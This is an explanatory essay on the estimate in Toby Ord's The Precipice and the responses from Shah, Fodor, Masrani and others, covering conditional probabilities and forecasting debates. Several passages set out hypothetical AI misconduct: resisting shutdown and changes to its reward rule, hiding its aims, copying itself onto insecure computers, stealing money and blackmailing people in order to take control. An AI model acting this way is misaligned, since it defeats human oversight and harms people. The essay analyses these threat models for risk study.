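# How machine learning researchers received Toby Ord's one-in-ten estimate of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI

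## The estimate and how Ord reached it

Toby Ord is an Australian philosopher at the University of Oxford who studies existential risks, dangers that could permanently ruin humanity's prospects. In *The Precipice: Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity* (March 2020), he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned artificial intelligence within the next hundred years at about one in ten. Unaligned AI is, roughly, AI whose goals differ from what its makers or humanity want, though Ord does not define the term exactly. Few machine learning researchers have addressed his estimate directly. Much of the later argument about "ten percent" concerns figures from surveys or researchers' public statements, which often measure something other than what Ord estimated.

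Ord took his first degree in computer science and then turned to philosophy. When the book appeared, he was a senior research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and had helped to start effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. The podcast host Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2026, says he is now a senior researcher at the university's AI Governance Initiative. Ord explained most plainly where the number came from in an earlier conversation with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation of which he was a trustee, in the week of the book's release. *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020) contains the transcript.

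### The table of risks

Chapter 6 of the book has a table with Ord's best guess at the chance of existential catastrophe from each source over the next hundred years. Wiblin read most of the entries aloud in the 2020 interview, and Michael Aird discusses the rest in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020).

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate, next hundred years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
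| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| All sources together | 1 in 6 |

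The entry for AI is three times the next largest, a hundred times the entry for nuclear war, and more than half of the total.

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction would qualify, and so would a permanent collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia. He dates the catastrophe to the moment when humanity loses that potential, which may come well before anyone dies. For an asteroid, that would be the last point at which a deflection mission or a store of food could still have helped.

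This definition matters a great deal for AI. Wiblin introduced the table as a list of chances of human extinction, but Ord said later in the same conversation that he was "not claiming that AI is an extinction risk". He doubted that even an AI system that went badly wrong would want to kill everyone, since humans might be the most interesting thing within its reach. In the bad outcome he described, people are kept alive by a system that uses them for its own ends, and they have no say over the future. Because that outcome counts in full towards the one in ten, his chance of extinction from AI must be lower, but the table doesn't list it separately.

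### What kind of number it is

The one-in-ten estimate is a subjective probability, or credence, which is a number for how strongly a person believes something. A credence need not be a measured frequency. Ord applies the word "subjective" to the whole table.

The usual way to estimate the chance of a new event is to infer it from a chosen set of past events, called a reference class. Ord could do this for some of his estimates. For all natural extinction risks combined, he uses humanity's record of surviving about 2,000 centuries. Had the risk been 1 percent per century, the chance of surviving all of them would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about two in a billion, so the true rate is almost certainly far lower. There is no such record for machines more intelligent than people. When Arden Koehler, his other interviewer, remarked that the least precedented risks seemed to get the largest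 numbers, Ord agreed that the connection was strong, because precedent supplies the data that can confirm a low rate. He added that the large estimates for uncertain risks could also change the most with a small amount of new evidence.

Calibration is the match between a forecaster's stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 10 percent to each of a hundred events, about ten should occur. Nobody can check Ord's table this way because, as a reader noted in the comments under Aird's post, it has too few events, and most are very unlikely or very far off. The same reader suggested testing Ord on other questions and hoping that the result carries over.

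Ord kept these numbers apart from the rest of the book for that sort of reason. The chapters on each risk give scientists' figures where they exist, such as the chance that a large asteroid strikes the Earth. But he told Wiblin and colleagues that it would have been almost irresponsible to write a whole book about such dangers and describe them only in words, because a reader cannot tell whether "serious" means one in a million or something much higher. He did not expect his discussion of a risk to compel anyone to accept his number. *A critique of The Precipice*, written by four participants in a criticism exercise for effective altruists, describes the estimates as plausibility judgments that Ord formed from intuition, general knowledge and expert opinion, which fits his own account.

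### One in two times one in five

Ord splits the estimate for AI into two parts. One is the chance that people develop something more intelligent than humanity in the next hundred years, which he puts at about 50 percent. The other is the chance that, if they do, humanity loses its future. He put the chance of coming through with humanity still in charge at 80 percent, which leaves 20 percent for the loss. The product is his estimate:

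P(catastrophe) = P(arrival) × P(loss | arrival) = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

The vertical bar means "given that".

For the one-in-two chance, Ord writes in the book that he starts from the expert community's overall view about AI that can outperform humans at almost every task. His main evidence is a 2016 survey of more than 300 machine learning researchers, who on average gave an even chance of such AI by 2061. In the interview he added that surveys of the public also give about 50 percent for this century, that his own knowledge of the field pointed the same way, and that anyone with a wildly different number should therefore have to justify it. If anything, he rounded down, since researchers who give 50 percent by 2061 must give at least that much by 2120.

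Ord supports the one-in-five chance with an argument in the book's section on AI, and has no comparable source for it. He argues that humans, unlike chimpanzees and blackbirds, control their own fate because human mental abilities are unmatched. Anyone who builds something more intelligent gives up that advantage and needs a very good plan for keeping control. Ord then considers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to collect reward, and which he took to be part of a leading route to such AI. Human values are too complex for developers to write into the rule that determines what earns reward, and developers are not close to inferring those values from people's behaviour. Any near-term attempt would leave out things that people care about. A sufficiently intelligent system with such a flawed rule would have reason to avoid shutdown, prevent changes to the rule and gather resources,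 because each would help it collect more reward. It would also have reason to hide all this until people could no longer stop it.

Ord describes how an AI system could take control without robots. It could hide copies of itself on insecure computers around the world, take over millions more, use them to steal money, and pay, blackmail or persuade people to act on its behalf. Hackers and criminals have already done each of these things. He calls the further step, from the power of a large criminal underworld to control of the world, more speculative.

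All this supports the claim that a loss of control is plausible, but it does not support 20 percent over 5 or 50. Ord based the number on the views of people who work on alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals that humans want them to have. They were finding the problem extremely difficult and were not very hopeful, so he found it hard to justify a better than 80 percent chance of success. This is weak evidence, because people who expect the problem to be hard are more likely to choose to work on it.

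Ord also considered a reason for a lower estimate. If the danger were obvious, one would hope that nobody would finish building the system or turn it on. He thought this argument worked less well than one might hope. States built nuclear arsenals knowing they could destroy both sides, and some planners counted that as an advantage. And if developers disagree about the risk, with some putting it at 50 percent and others at 2 percent, those who think it is small will be the ones who go ahead.

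The estimate already allows for efforts to reduce the risk. If humanity carried on with business as usual, mostly ignoring these dangers, Ord would put the total risk from all sources at about one in three. He expects people to respond as the technologies mature and near misses make their power impossible to ignore, which brings the total down to one in six. He compared the situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which humanity will probably remove. He gave no business-as-usual figure for AI on its own, though AI and engineered pandemics were the risks he had in mind when he explained why he expected a response. A critic who wants to go below one in ten because people will notice the problem and fix it would therefore have to argue that the response will be better than Ord already assumes.

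### Where to start without data

Ord accepted researchers' view that the chance of arrival was about even, and saw no reason to start out nearly certain that humanity would stay in control afterwards. He said that a reasonable first impression of the chance that it will not lies between 5 and 95 percent. This first impression serves as a Bayesian prior, the probability a person holds before looking at the evidence in question and adjusts as evidence comes in. Scientists often give a startling claim a tiny prior and leave its proponents to argue for a higher probability. In Ord's view, a deliberately sceptical prior serves a social purpose, such as limiting false positives, and should not be used when someone is simply working out what to believe.

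That span is very wide. Multiplying its ends by the even chance of arrival gives 2.5 and 47.5 percent. But Ord offered the span as a range of sensible starting points, not as an error bar on his conclusion.

Ord conceded that where evidence is thin, people who start with different estimates may continue to disagree. But he thinks their estimates are closer than they look, which Bayes' rule can illustrate. The rule works on odds, and a risk of 1 percent means odds of 1 to 99, while 10 percent means odds of 1 to 9. To move from 1 percent to 10 percent, a person needs evidence that is eleven times as likely to appear if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Moving from 2 percent, the sceptic's figure that Ord used in the interview, takes evidence about five and a half times as likely. Ord thinks shifts of this size are easy to bring about in a field that relies so much on judgment. However,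 evidence of the same strength against the catastrophe could lower his own estimate to 1 or 2 percent.

Koehler worried that this approach would justify alarm about almost anything, since people are most uncertain about the dangers they have not even thought of. Wiblin agreed that it might, unless there were some positive clue that the thing in question is bad. Ord accepted the point and gave two such clues: the analogy with humanity's rise to power through intelligence, and the arguments that goal-directed systems would have reason to deceive people and take control from them. He said he would be a lot less concerned without these. He would also worry much less about an advanced system that only answered questions and that nobody could or would turn into an agent (a system that acts to pursue goals). So although Ord does not start from a tiny prior, his one-in-five chance depends on particular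 arguments about how AI will behave, and a machine learning researcher who finds those arguments weak has reason to lower it.

### Researchers' opinions as an input

Ord calls the case for existential risk from AI the most speculative case for a major risk in the book. He suggests judging how speculative it is by first asking what people in the field think. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, had called the worry "very much a fringe argument" that alarmed luminaries such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk but not the people who work on AI. Ord agrees that this, if true, would be a good reason for scepticism.

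Ord argued that concern about the risk from AI had serious support in the field. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, whose textbook is the most widely used in AI, had warned of the risk and set up a research centre to work on alignment. Shane Legg, the chief scientist of the AI company DeepMind, had given similar warnings. In the 2016 survey, half of the respondents put the chance that advanced AI would have an "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" long-term effect at 5 percent or more. Ord did not claim that any of this proves the danger is real.

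Ord traced much of the remaining disagreement to different ideas of caution. When the physicists Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi first discussed an atomic bomb, Fermi thought it conservative to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it conservative to assume that the bomb would work and take precautions. Ord saw the same split at a 2015 conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico. Everyone there wanted "conservative assumptions" about progress, but half meant allowing for slow progress and half meant allowing for a danger that arrives early.

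Ord therefore based only part of the one-in-ten estimate on researchers' opinions. He took the even chance of arrival almost directly from them, but not the chance of losing the future. Had he multiplied one half by the survey's 5 percent, he would have reached 2.5 percent, a quarter of his actual figure. The comparison is loose, because an "extremely bad" effect and an existential catastrophe are different outcomes, but it indicates that he differed from the typical respondent mainly on what happens after such AI arrives. Because Ord drew partly on researchers' opinions, a later finding that researchers give a number close to his would not be wholly independent support for it.

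### Which harms, and how uncertain

Aird, who was then working with the research group Convergence Analysis, raised two questions about the estimate soon after the book appeared. He asked which harms it covers, and he listed five kinds of AI catastrophe:

- An AI system does not even try to follow its operators' instructions or values, and perhaps schemes to seize power.
- A system tries to follow them and makes a catastrophic mistake.
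- A system faithfully serves a malicious or power-hungry operator.
- A system follows the values that humanity believes it holds, and these turn out to differ from what people would value on reflection.
- A system with no goals of its own upsets something else, such as the balance between nuclear powers.

Ord writes mostly about a system that seizes control, which he finds the most plausible danger. In a later talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, he confirmed this focus and linked the scenario to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom. But the book also mentions deliberate misuse and people gradually handing over more power to AI, and it is unclear whether Ord counts these in the one in ten. Aird saw three possibilities. The estimate might cover every kind of harm. It might cover only some because Ord thinks the others negligible, which Aird doubted, since the table lists a risk as small as one in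 a billion. Or it might leave out other substantial harms, in which case Ord would put the total risk from AI above one in ten.

In the interview, Ord counts any way in which humanity fails to stay in charge after more intelligent AI arrives, which includes a gradual loss of control as well as a sudden takeover. His multiplication appears to leave out a system that upsets nuclear strategy, because such a system need not be more intelligent than humanity. It is less clear whether he includes misuse, because a human would still be in charge if a dictator used an obedient AI.

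Aird also questioned the caption to the table, where Ord warns that each entry "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". For AI, that means a range of about 3 to 30 percent. Aird found this surprisingly narrow for such a subject and thought it might still be appropriate to doubt even the order of magnitude after years of research. The room for error is also lopsided for large entries. The true risk from AI cannot be more than ten times Ord's figure, since no probability exceeds one, but it could be hundreds of times smaller.

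A commenter suggested that the factor of 3 may have come from Ord rounding his estimates to the nearest power of ten. Such rounding changes a number by at most a factor of the square root of ten, about 3.16, so "the right order of magnitude" and "within a factor of 3" amount to the same claim. This explanation fits the AI entry but not entries such as 1 in 30 and 1 in 50, and it does not show that Ord's confidence in the order of magnitude was justified.

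A remark Ord made in the interview makes the narrow range easier to understand. He imagined that someone better informed than anyone alive would assign a particular chance to an AI catastrophe. He does not know what that chance is, so he spreads his guess over a broad range and takes the average. When a range covers several orders of magnitude, the high values dominate its average. Someone who thinks the informed figure is equally likely to be 20 percent or 0.1 percent has an average of about 10 percent, which is a hundred times the lower figure. Ord could then be fairly confident that his average will stay between 3 and 30 percent for now and still think that better evidence may one day show the risk to be far smaller.

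## Researchers who answered with a number of their own

Rohin Shah, a machine learning researcher who works on alignment, compared his own estimate with Ord's and concluded that they did not disagree much. Unlike Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg, who reject the number itself, he accepted Ord's question and discussed how high the probability should be. Few others did so by name, and they mostly wrote in online discussions.

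### Shah's one in ten

Shah gave his figure in August 2019, before Ord's book came out, when he was a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, interviewed him for *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019). His very rough guess was a 90 percent chance that advanced AI will not cause human extinction by "adversarially optimizing against humans". That leaves about a 10 percent chance that an AI system will pursue its own goals until humanity is extinct.

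Shah made this guess assuming no additional intervention from current longtermists, a group that gives great moral weight to the distant future and includes many of the people working to reduce existential risk. He did not factor in other researchers' opinions or set a deadline.

After the book appeared, Shah wrote in an online discussion that his one in ten assumed no action from longtermists, while Ord's comparable figure was one in five, given that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever humans can) arrives this century. He then supposed that longtermists could halve the risk:

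Shah: 0.10 without longtermist action × 0.5 = 0.05 with it

Ord: 0.10 in all cases ÷ 0.5 chance of arrival = 0.20 given arrival

Shah thought his 5 percent would rise very slightly if AGI arrived this century, because people would have less time to prepare. His estimate and Ord's then differed by about a factor of four, which he considered small given the uncertainty. The two figures of one in ten describe different situations, so the disagreement appears only after both are converted.

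The size of the gap also depends on how the estimates are converted. In a later discussion, Shah put the chance of AGI within a century at 80 percent. Multiplying that by 5 percent gives a risk of about 4 percent over the century, and Ord's 10 percent is two and a half times as high. The gap narrows because Shah, though less worried than Ord about what would follow AGI, was more confident that it would arrive.

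Even this comparison is inexact. The 2019 figure was for extinction, and Shah confirmed in the later discussion that he meant only misalignment. He had also described people slowly ceding the economy to AI systems, without any deception, until they lost control of the future. Ord would count that as an existential catastrophe, but it falls outside the wording of Shah's original guess.

Shah called his one in twenty "very made up", even more so than his one in ten. He later said he was pessimistic about a sudden jump in AI capabilities, which should perhaps add 4 percentage points. The resulting 9 percent is a little under half of Ord's one in five. Shah also reported that Ord preferred unconditional estimates, because it is usually unclear what a condition rules out, but had liked the condition "without action from longtermists" when the two spoke in person.

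Shah's main reason for optimism was that AI would improve gradually. He expected systems to fail in smaller ways before they could fail catastrophically, and researchers to fix the causes. As a precedent, he cited the large amount of research that followed the discovery that AI systems could be unfair. Ord's scenario requires a system to hide its aims until nobody can stop it. Shah agreed that extinction would almost certainly involve deception, but he would be very surprised if people had not first caught an AI system deceiving them in some less serious case.

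He also doubted that an AI would consist of a goal and a general ability to pursue it. He thought training gives a system habits that tend to earn reward, which it follows without working out what would earn the most. He claimed that this weakens the original arguments that AI is dangerous, but not that it makes AI safe.

Shah now heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. He told Wiblin in December 2025 that catastrophic misalignment was plausible but unlikely, and that he knew of no argument strong enough to make him expect it by default. One of his reasons was that companies were then running reinforcement learning on tasks lasting a week at most, which he thought would teach models to seek short-term reward rather than form ambitious plans. He stresses in the 80,000 Hours transcript that these are his own opinions, not Google's.

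### Fodor's four steps

James Fodor reached a much lower number in a 2020 review of Ord's book. He answers Ord directly, but his review is poor evidence of what machine learning researchers thought. He was involved in effective altruism but apparently not in the AI safety community, and he wrote about AI researchers as members of another profession.

Fodor accepted that a much smaller risk could still deserve more attention. However, Ord's central claim, that humanity cannot survive many centuries at the present level of risk, depends on how large the risk is. If the risk from AI were 10 percent in every century, humanity would have about a 35 percent chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe for ten centuries. At Fodor's figure of 1 in 2,000, the chance would be 99.5 percent.

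Fodor split the catastrophe into four steps, gave each a probability and multiplied them. Shah replied in the comments with his own probabilities for the same steps, then gave a version in which many AI systems take over together.

| Step, given the steps before it | Fodor | Shah, one AI system | Shah, many AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives within a century | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| AI gains the power to take over | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 for power and motive together |
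| AI has a motive to take over | 0.1 | 0.3 | included above |
| Humanity dies out or permanently loses control | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Product | 0.0005 | 0.012 | 0.08 |

Fodor gave the same even chance as Ord that AGI would arrive, although he doubted that AI researchers could predict it. He thought psychologists or neuroscientists might be better able to judge what it would take to exceed human abilities. Shah replied that it made no sense to say "we can't know" when AGI will come and then conclude that the risk is low.

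Fodor argued that intelligence does not automatically bring power. His examples were Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan, who were not the greatest minds of their time but rose by taking over existing organisations and winning people's loyalty. He doubted that a system without a body could do the same. Shah saw no reason why an AI system could not deal with people through a laptop screen, as everyone was doing during the pandemic. He added that if some quality other than intelligence brings power, future AI may well surpass humans in that too.

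Fodor also thought Ord had assumed a machine that maximises a reward. Humans often settle for what is good enough, and AI might too. He thought people would probably first build AI by simulating a human brain, which they could then raise much as they raise children. Shah agreed that Ord's argument relied too much on reinforcement learning. He preferred the argument in Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which applies to almost any system that pursues a fixed objective. A highly intelligent system of that kind would have the motives Ord described, so researchers need to change how they build AI. Shah acknowledged that this argument gives no probability, since researchers may make that change anyway.

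Another commenter, who broadly agreed with Shah, found even this argument dubious because in modern machine learning the objective goes to the training algorithm, and the trained system's goals depend on the training process in complicated ways. The commenter compared warnings about perfect optimisers to a warning against bigger bombs because a big enough one would collapse into a black hole. Shah answered that he would take that warning seriously if he did not know how big was too big. Like Ord's critics, the commenter was unhappy with the published arguments behind Ord's estimate, and complained that no source online yet made a satisfactory case that AGI would be dangerous.

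The last step makes the largest single difference between Fodor's product and Shah's first one. Fodor gave only a 10 percent chance that an AI system that had seized power would destroy humanity or keep control for good, because its values might change over time. Shah put the chance that a system misaligned enough to subjugate people would later change in a way that freed them below 1 percent. Replacing only Fodor's 0.1 with Shah's 0.99 raises his total from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 200. Fodor's argument is weak because an AI system whose values change need not come to value human freedom, and one that expects its values to change has reason to prevent that.

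Shah's final figure of 8 percent is close to Ord's 10 percent, but he reached it differently. He thought AGI was more likely to arrive than Ord did, and he put the chance of catastrophe if it arrived at about 10 percent, half of Ord's estimate for that step.

One disagreement between Fodor and Shah has since been tested. Fodor listed limits of existing methods that he thought would take substantially new ideas to overcome. Shah thought most of Fodor's objections about simple game environments were already out of date, and bet that within five years AI would also work well on tasks with no clear measure of success. In March 2023 Shah added a note that ChatGPT and similar systems had met that condition. This counts against Fodor's view of the technology but has little bearing on whether AI would want to take over or could hold on to power.

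### How multiplication can mislead

Fodor said his numbers should not be taken very seriously, but defended the method as more transparent than Ord's. Shah agreed it was good for people to write down their reasoning. But the method can produce a low number almost by itself, an error Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), named the multiple-stage fallacy.

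In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, an alignment researcher accuses a philosophy blogger of this error. The blogger had multiplied five stages to reach a risk of 2.6 percent. Even if each of five stages has a 90 percent chance of going wrong, the chance that all of them do is only 59 percent. At 80 percent each, it is about one in three. Yudkowsky identified three ways in which such a calculation goes astray:

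- People do not change their view of the later stages enough after supposing that the earlier ones have happened.
- They overlook other routes to the same result.
- They tend to choose middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look improbable.

All three points help to explain Fodor's result, though the essay is not about him. Shah put the chance of a motive at 30 percent in the single-system case. He reasoned that an AI system that had already gained overwhelming power would probably have taken people by surprise, and that people in that world would be less likely to have solved alignment. His total rose from about 1 percent to 8 percent when he allowed for many systems acting together.

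Fodor also got his probabilities partly by converting words into fixed numbers. He judged three of the steps "unlikely" and gave each a probability of 10 percent. Had he used 20 percent instead, his total would have been 0.4 percent, eight times as high, with no change in his arguments.

Splitting an outcome into parts biases estimates against it, so splitting survival can push the estimated risk up. In the essay's example, someone divides humanity's survival into a hundred separate years and gives each a 99 percent chance. A 1 percent risk seems modest for any one year, but it implies a 63 percent chance of catastrophe over the century.

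The blogger had anticipated this objection, replying that people also make the opposite mistake, the conjunction fallacy, when they forget that several uncertain things must all be true. This is a fair defence of splitting an estimate into stages in general, and the essay's author accepts that reasoning this way is sometimes good. The method is sound when each probability assumes the earlier steps have happened and the stages cover every important route. Ord's calculation multiplies only two numbers, so it is less exposed to the bias that splitting can introduce, but it leaves more of the reasoning behind the one in five unstated.

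*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. To see whether regrouping the stages changed the answer, Carlsmith reworded the argument in several ways, and a version with only three premises gave about 5 percent. When he tried low and high values for the premises of his main argument, the total ranged from about 1 to 40 percent. Splitting an argument carefully shows where an estimate comes from, but Carlsmith's range was still wider than the factor of 3 either way that Ord gave for his own estimates.

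AI Impacts lists 2020 estimates of 5% from Shah, 0.05% from Fodor and 50% from Buck Shlegeris, another alignment researcher. The highest is a thousand times the lowest, though the estimates are for slightly different outcomes, and Shah and Shlegeris gave theirs on a podcast about alignment.

### The complaint that one in ten is too low

Some people who follow alignment research closely found Ord's number surprisingly low. An online question, *Why is Toby Ord's likelihood of human extinction due to AI so low?*, contrasts it with the views of researchers at MIRI, who are among the most pessimistic in the field. Shah would not have been surprised if the median estimate there was around 50 percent, and Yudkowsky was nearly certain of catastrophe.

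Shlegeris cited a survey by Rob Bensinger in which people working on long-term AI risk gave an average closer to Ord's figure than to MIRI's. Another person replied that Ord's figure is not for extinction alone, and did not think that researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, where Ord worked, held a common view much higher or lower than his. Shah had the impression that even 5 percent would put him on the pessimistic side at the institute, and that Ord was more pessimistic still.

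A third commenter asked instead why Yudkowsky was so far from everybody else. By Bayes' rule, moving from 10 to 50 percent takes evidence that favours catastrophe nine to one, while moving from 50 to 99 percent takes evidence that favours it ninety-nine to one. Ord's estimate was therefore much nearer to even odds than Yudkowsky's. The commenter thought the risk was low, and that even a 0.01 percent chance of extinction gave AI developers a lot of credit.

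Part of the gap comes from what each number is conditional on. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with modern methods, and they hope governments will prevent that. Ord's one in ten already includes the chance that such AI never arrives this century, so his one in five, which assumes it does arrive, is the better comparison. It is still inexact because Ord also allows for efforts to reduce the risk. The disagreement remains large, but comparing one in ten with near certainty exaggerates it.

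One person replied that even a 10 percent risk would deserve a great deal of resources. The questioner accepted this as an argument for spending much more on alignment research, but not for stronger measures, such as regulation that would make AGI impossible to develop. In another discussion, a commenter disputed the idea that a 10 percent estimate showed a lack of engagement or imagination, and gave Ord as a counterexample. The people in that discussion were using the number to judge how seriously someone had thought about AI risk, and none of them examined how Ord had reached it.

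### Citations and silence

Papers that cite Ord's estimate mostly repeat it as background. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) adopts his definition of existential risk and repeats his one-in-ten estimate without disputing it. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) also cites the figure, but applies it to the 21st century, which ends about twenty years before Ord's hundred-year period. A table in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) presents Ord's probabilities as chances of human extinction, the same mistake Wiblin made when he introduced them in 2020.

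Other papers cite Ord's book, *The Precipice*, without relying on his estimate. *AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?* (2024) cites him for discussing AI alongside nuclear and biological weapons. It argues that safety measures could make matters worse, but it starts by assuming that the existential threat is real, so the argument doesn't depend on his estimate. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) includes *The Precipice* among its references. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) takes its figures on expert concern about AI from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, a survey and the head of an AI company.

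All these papers are about the risks, safety or governance of AI. They show that Ord's estimate entered that literature, but not that it reached researchers who publish almost only on designing models and training methods. Researchers can also cite a number in a review of earlier work without testing it or agreeing with it.

Yann LeCun, one of the field's best-known sceptics about existential risk, has not replied to Ord directly, as far as is known. When he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he called talk of an existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous", according to Digital Trends' *AI 'godfather' says fears of existential threat are overblown*. He was rejecting the general idea that AI will take over the world, which he described as a projection of human nature onto machines. He would presumably find one in ten far too high, but his remark does not address Ord's reasoning. General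 scepticism from other prominent researchers, such as Andrew Ng, is not necessarily a response to Ord either.

The lack of direct replies cannot be counted as either agreement or rejection. Many machine learning researchers may never have read Ord's book, and others may have found his number reasonable or thought it too speculative to answer. Most of those who did reply already had a strong interest in AI risk, and some, like Shah, worked on reducing it, so the fact that several of them gave estimates near 10 percent is weak evidence of what a typical machine learning researcher would have answered.

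## The objection that a probability without data means nothing

Vaden Masrani thought Ord should not have put any number on the risk. Masrani was a machine learning researcher who worked on Bayesian inference, the use of Bayes' rule to learn from data, so he had no objection to the rule itself. In 2020 he and his podcast co-host, Ben Chugg, discussed what he saw as the misuse of probability among effective altruists. Mauricio, who was studying political science, economics and philosophy, wrote a critique of their conversation, and Masrani published their exchange on his blog in seven parts. The exchange covers probability in general, but Masrani took his main examples from *The Precipice*, including the one-in-ten estimate.

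### Belief in place of data

Masrani, in *Probabilities Without Measurements*, argued roughly as follows:

1. Probability calculations help people learn about the world because they summarise measurements of it, so they need a dataset.
2. Nobody has measurements of humanity's future from which to calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe.
3. A Bayesian can carry on anyway by putting a belief where the data should be and calling it a credence.
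4. Since no data constrain this number, it is in practice often made up, and people who rely on it claim knowledge they do not have.

Masrani was not a frequentist, someone who defines probability as how often an event happens over many trials. In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, he agreed that Bayesian methods are better in many ways, and he spent much of his research time programming them. But the programs needed real or simulated data, and he thought a number based on neither only measures how confident the speaker feels.

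Ord would accept much of this, since he calls his whole table subjective. He and Masrani disagree about whether an informed person's confidence is worth stating as a number.

Mauricio agreed that hearing someone's arguments is often more useful than hearing their credence. But he pointed out that most of Ord's book consists of arguments, which readers can still use if they distrust the numbers. He also agreed that a number can make guesswork look authoritative, and thought the remedy was to give a wide range. Pointing to the book's arguments is a good answer to the charge that Ord offered numbers instead of reasons, but a weaker defence of the one-in-five chance, because the arguments don't support that figure over others.

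A researcher who predicts Alzheimer's disease from genetic data made a similar complaint about Ord's book in the blog post *The case against assigning probabilities to existential risk*. When predicting Alzheimer's, the researcher can train a model on some patients, test it on others and check a suspicious result in large databases, but still distrusts associations with very rare genetic variants. An existential catastrophe has never happened, so there are no cases in which to look for risk factors. The researcher prefers words to numbers, and suggests that an honest range for such a risk is probably about 1 to 99 percent, so "grave risk" is about as accurate as anyone can be. However, that range is itself a numerical claim, and it excludes a risk of one in a thousand.

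### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Masrani also made an argument that would apply however much present data there was. He took it from the philosopher Karl Popper, whose book *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) attacks the idea that history follows laws or trends that let people forecast its course. Popper reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict this growth by scientific methods, because that would mean knowing today what people will only discover tomorrow. He concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history.

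Masrani extended this conclusion to probabilities. He argued that giving an event a 10 percent chance requires spreading probability over a set of possible events, and that in this case nobody knows what the set contains. He concluded that unconditional estimates of humanity's future, such as Ord's, are impossible, but he exempted conditional predictions, which state what will happen if something else happens first.

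Mauricio, in *Human Decision Making*, liked Popper's argument but did not see how it ruled out probabilities. He replied that people cannot predict most of the future but are not completely clueless about it. A forecaster also does not need to list every possible discovery. Either someone builds AI more intelligent than humanity by 2120 or nobody does, and these two possibilities cover every future, including those with inventions nobody has imagined. How to divide the probability between them is a separate problem, and the forecaster may have little idea how to do it.

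Masrani admitted that he had explained the step poorly. He narrowed his claim to forecasts of events that depend on future knowledge, which include superintelligent AI but not volcanic eruptions or the return of Halley's comet. In support, he quoted a footnote in which Ord says that new knowledge can reduce a risk to zero. For example, someone may think a lift could fall because its cable is frayed, then inspect the cable and find it sound. This example gives Masrani's claim little support, because a passenger still has to decide whether to get in before the inspection, and it matters to that decision whether frayed cables are common or rare.

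Masrani's exemption for conditional predictions also covers part of Ord's calculation. The one-in-two chance that more intelligent AI arrives is unconditional and depends directly on future discoveries. The one-in-five chance of losing the future is conditional on that arrival, so Masrani's original rule does not exclude it, even though it also depends on whether researchers will learn how to align such a system.

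The argument continued on an online forum for effective altruists, where Max Daniel of the Future of Humanity Institute asked why people can plan for climate change but not for AI. He thought predicting misaligned AI was harder than predicting the climate of 2100, but not a different kind of problem. Masrani, in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* (2021), replied that climate forecasts use physical laws, which always hold, while AI forecasts use trends, which can stop. For example, a child who is one foot tall at age one and two feet tall at age two will not be fifty feet tall at age fifty.

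This is a good reason to be unsure how fast AI will advance. But a person who is unsure whether a trend will continue can express that doubt as a probability. The contrast with climate is also less sharp than Masrani suggests, because the temperature in 2100 depends on how much greenhouse gas people emit, which depends in turn on technologies they have yet to invent. He accepts in an appendix that many climate forecasts for eighty or a hundred years ahead are close to meaningless.

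Two years later, Masrani defended prediction against another admirer of Popper, Brett Hall, who had called all predictions involving people prophecies. Masrani answered in *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?* (2023) that people make such predictions all the time, for instance that a landlord will be upset if the rent stops. He said that Popper's result covers only the course of human history, and that forecasts of specific events under specific conditions at specific times are fine because people can check them afterwards. His example of what Popper did rule out was a prediction of a technological singularity with no date. Ord's estimate has a time limit, but few people alive today will be able to check it in 2120, and a catastrophe might leave nobody free to do so.

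### Whose credence counts

Without data, one could rely on experts' credences. Masrani objected that the choice of experts is arbitrary, and asked why it should exclude theologians who study the end of the world and warn that it is coming.

Mauricio suggested choosing which experts to trust by their track record. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, had found that experts who consider many angles do better than chance, while those who "know one big thing" tend to do worse. Theologians who predict the end of the world have done very badly. Masrani replied that people usually decide whom to trust first and collect supporting evidence later. He said that half of America considers the conservative broadcaster Tucker Carlson an expert, and the other half considers the liberal broadcaster Rachel Maddow one.

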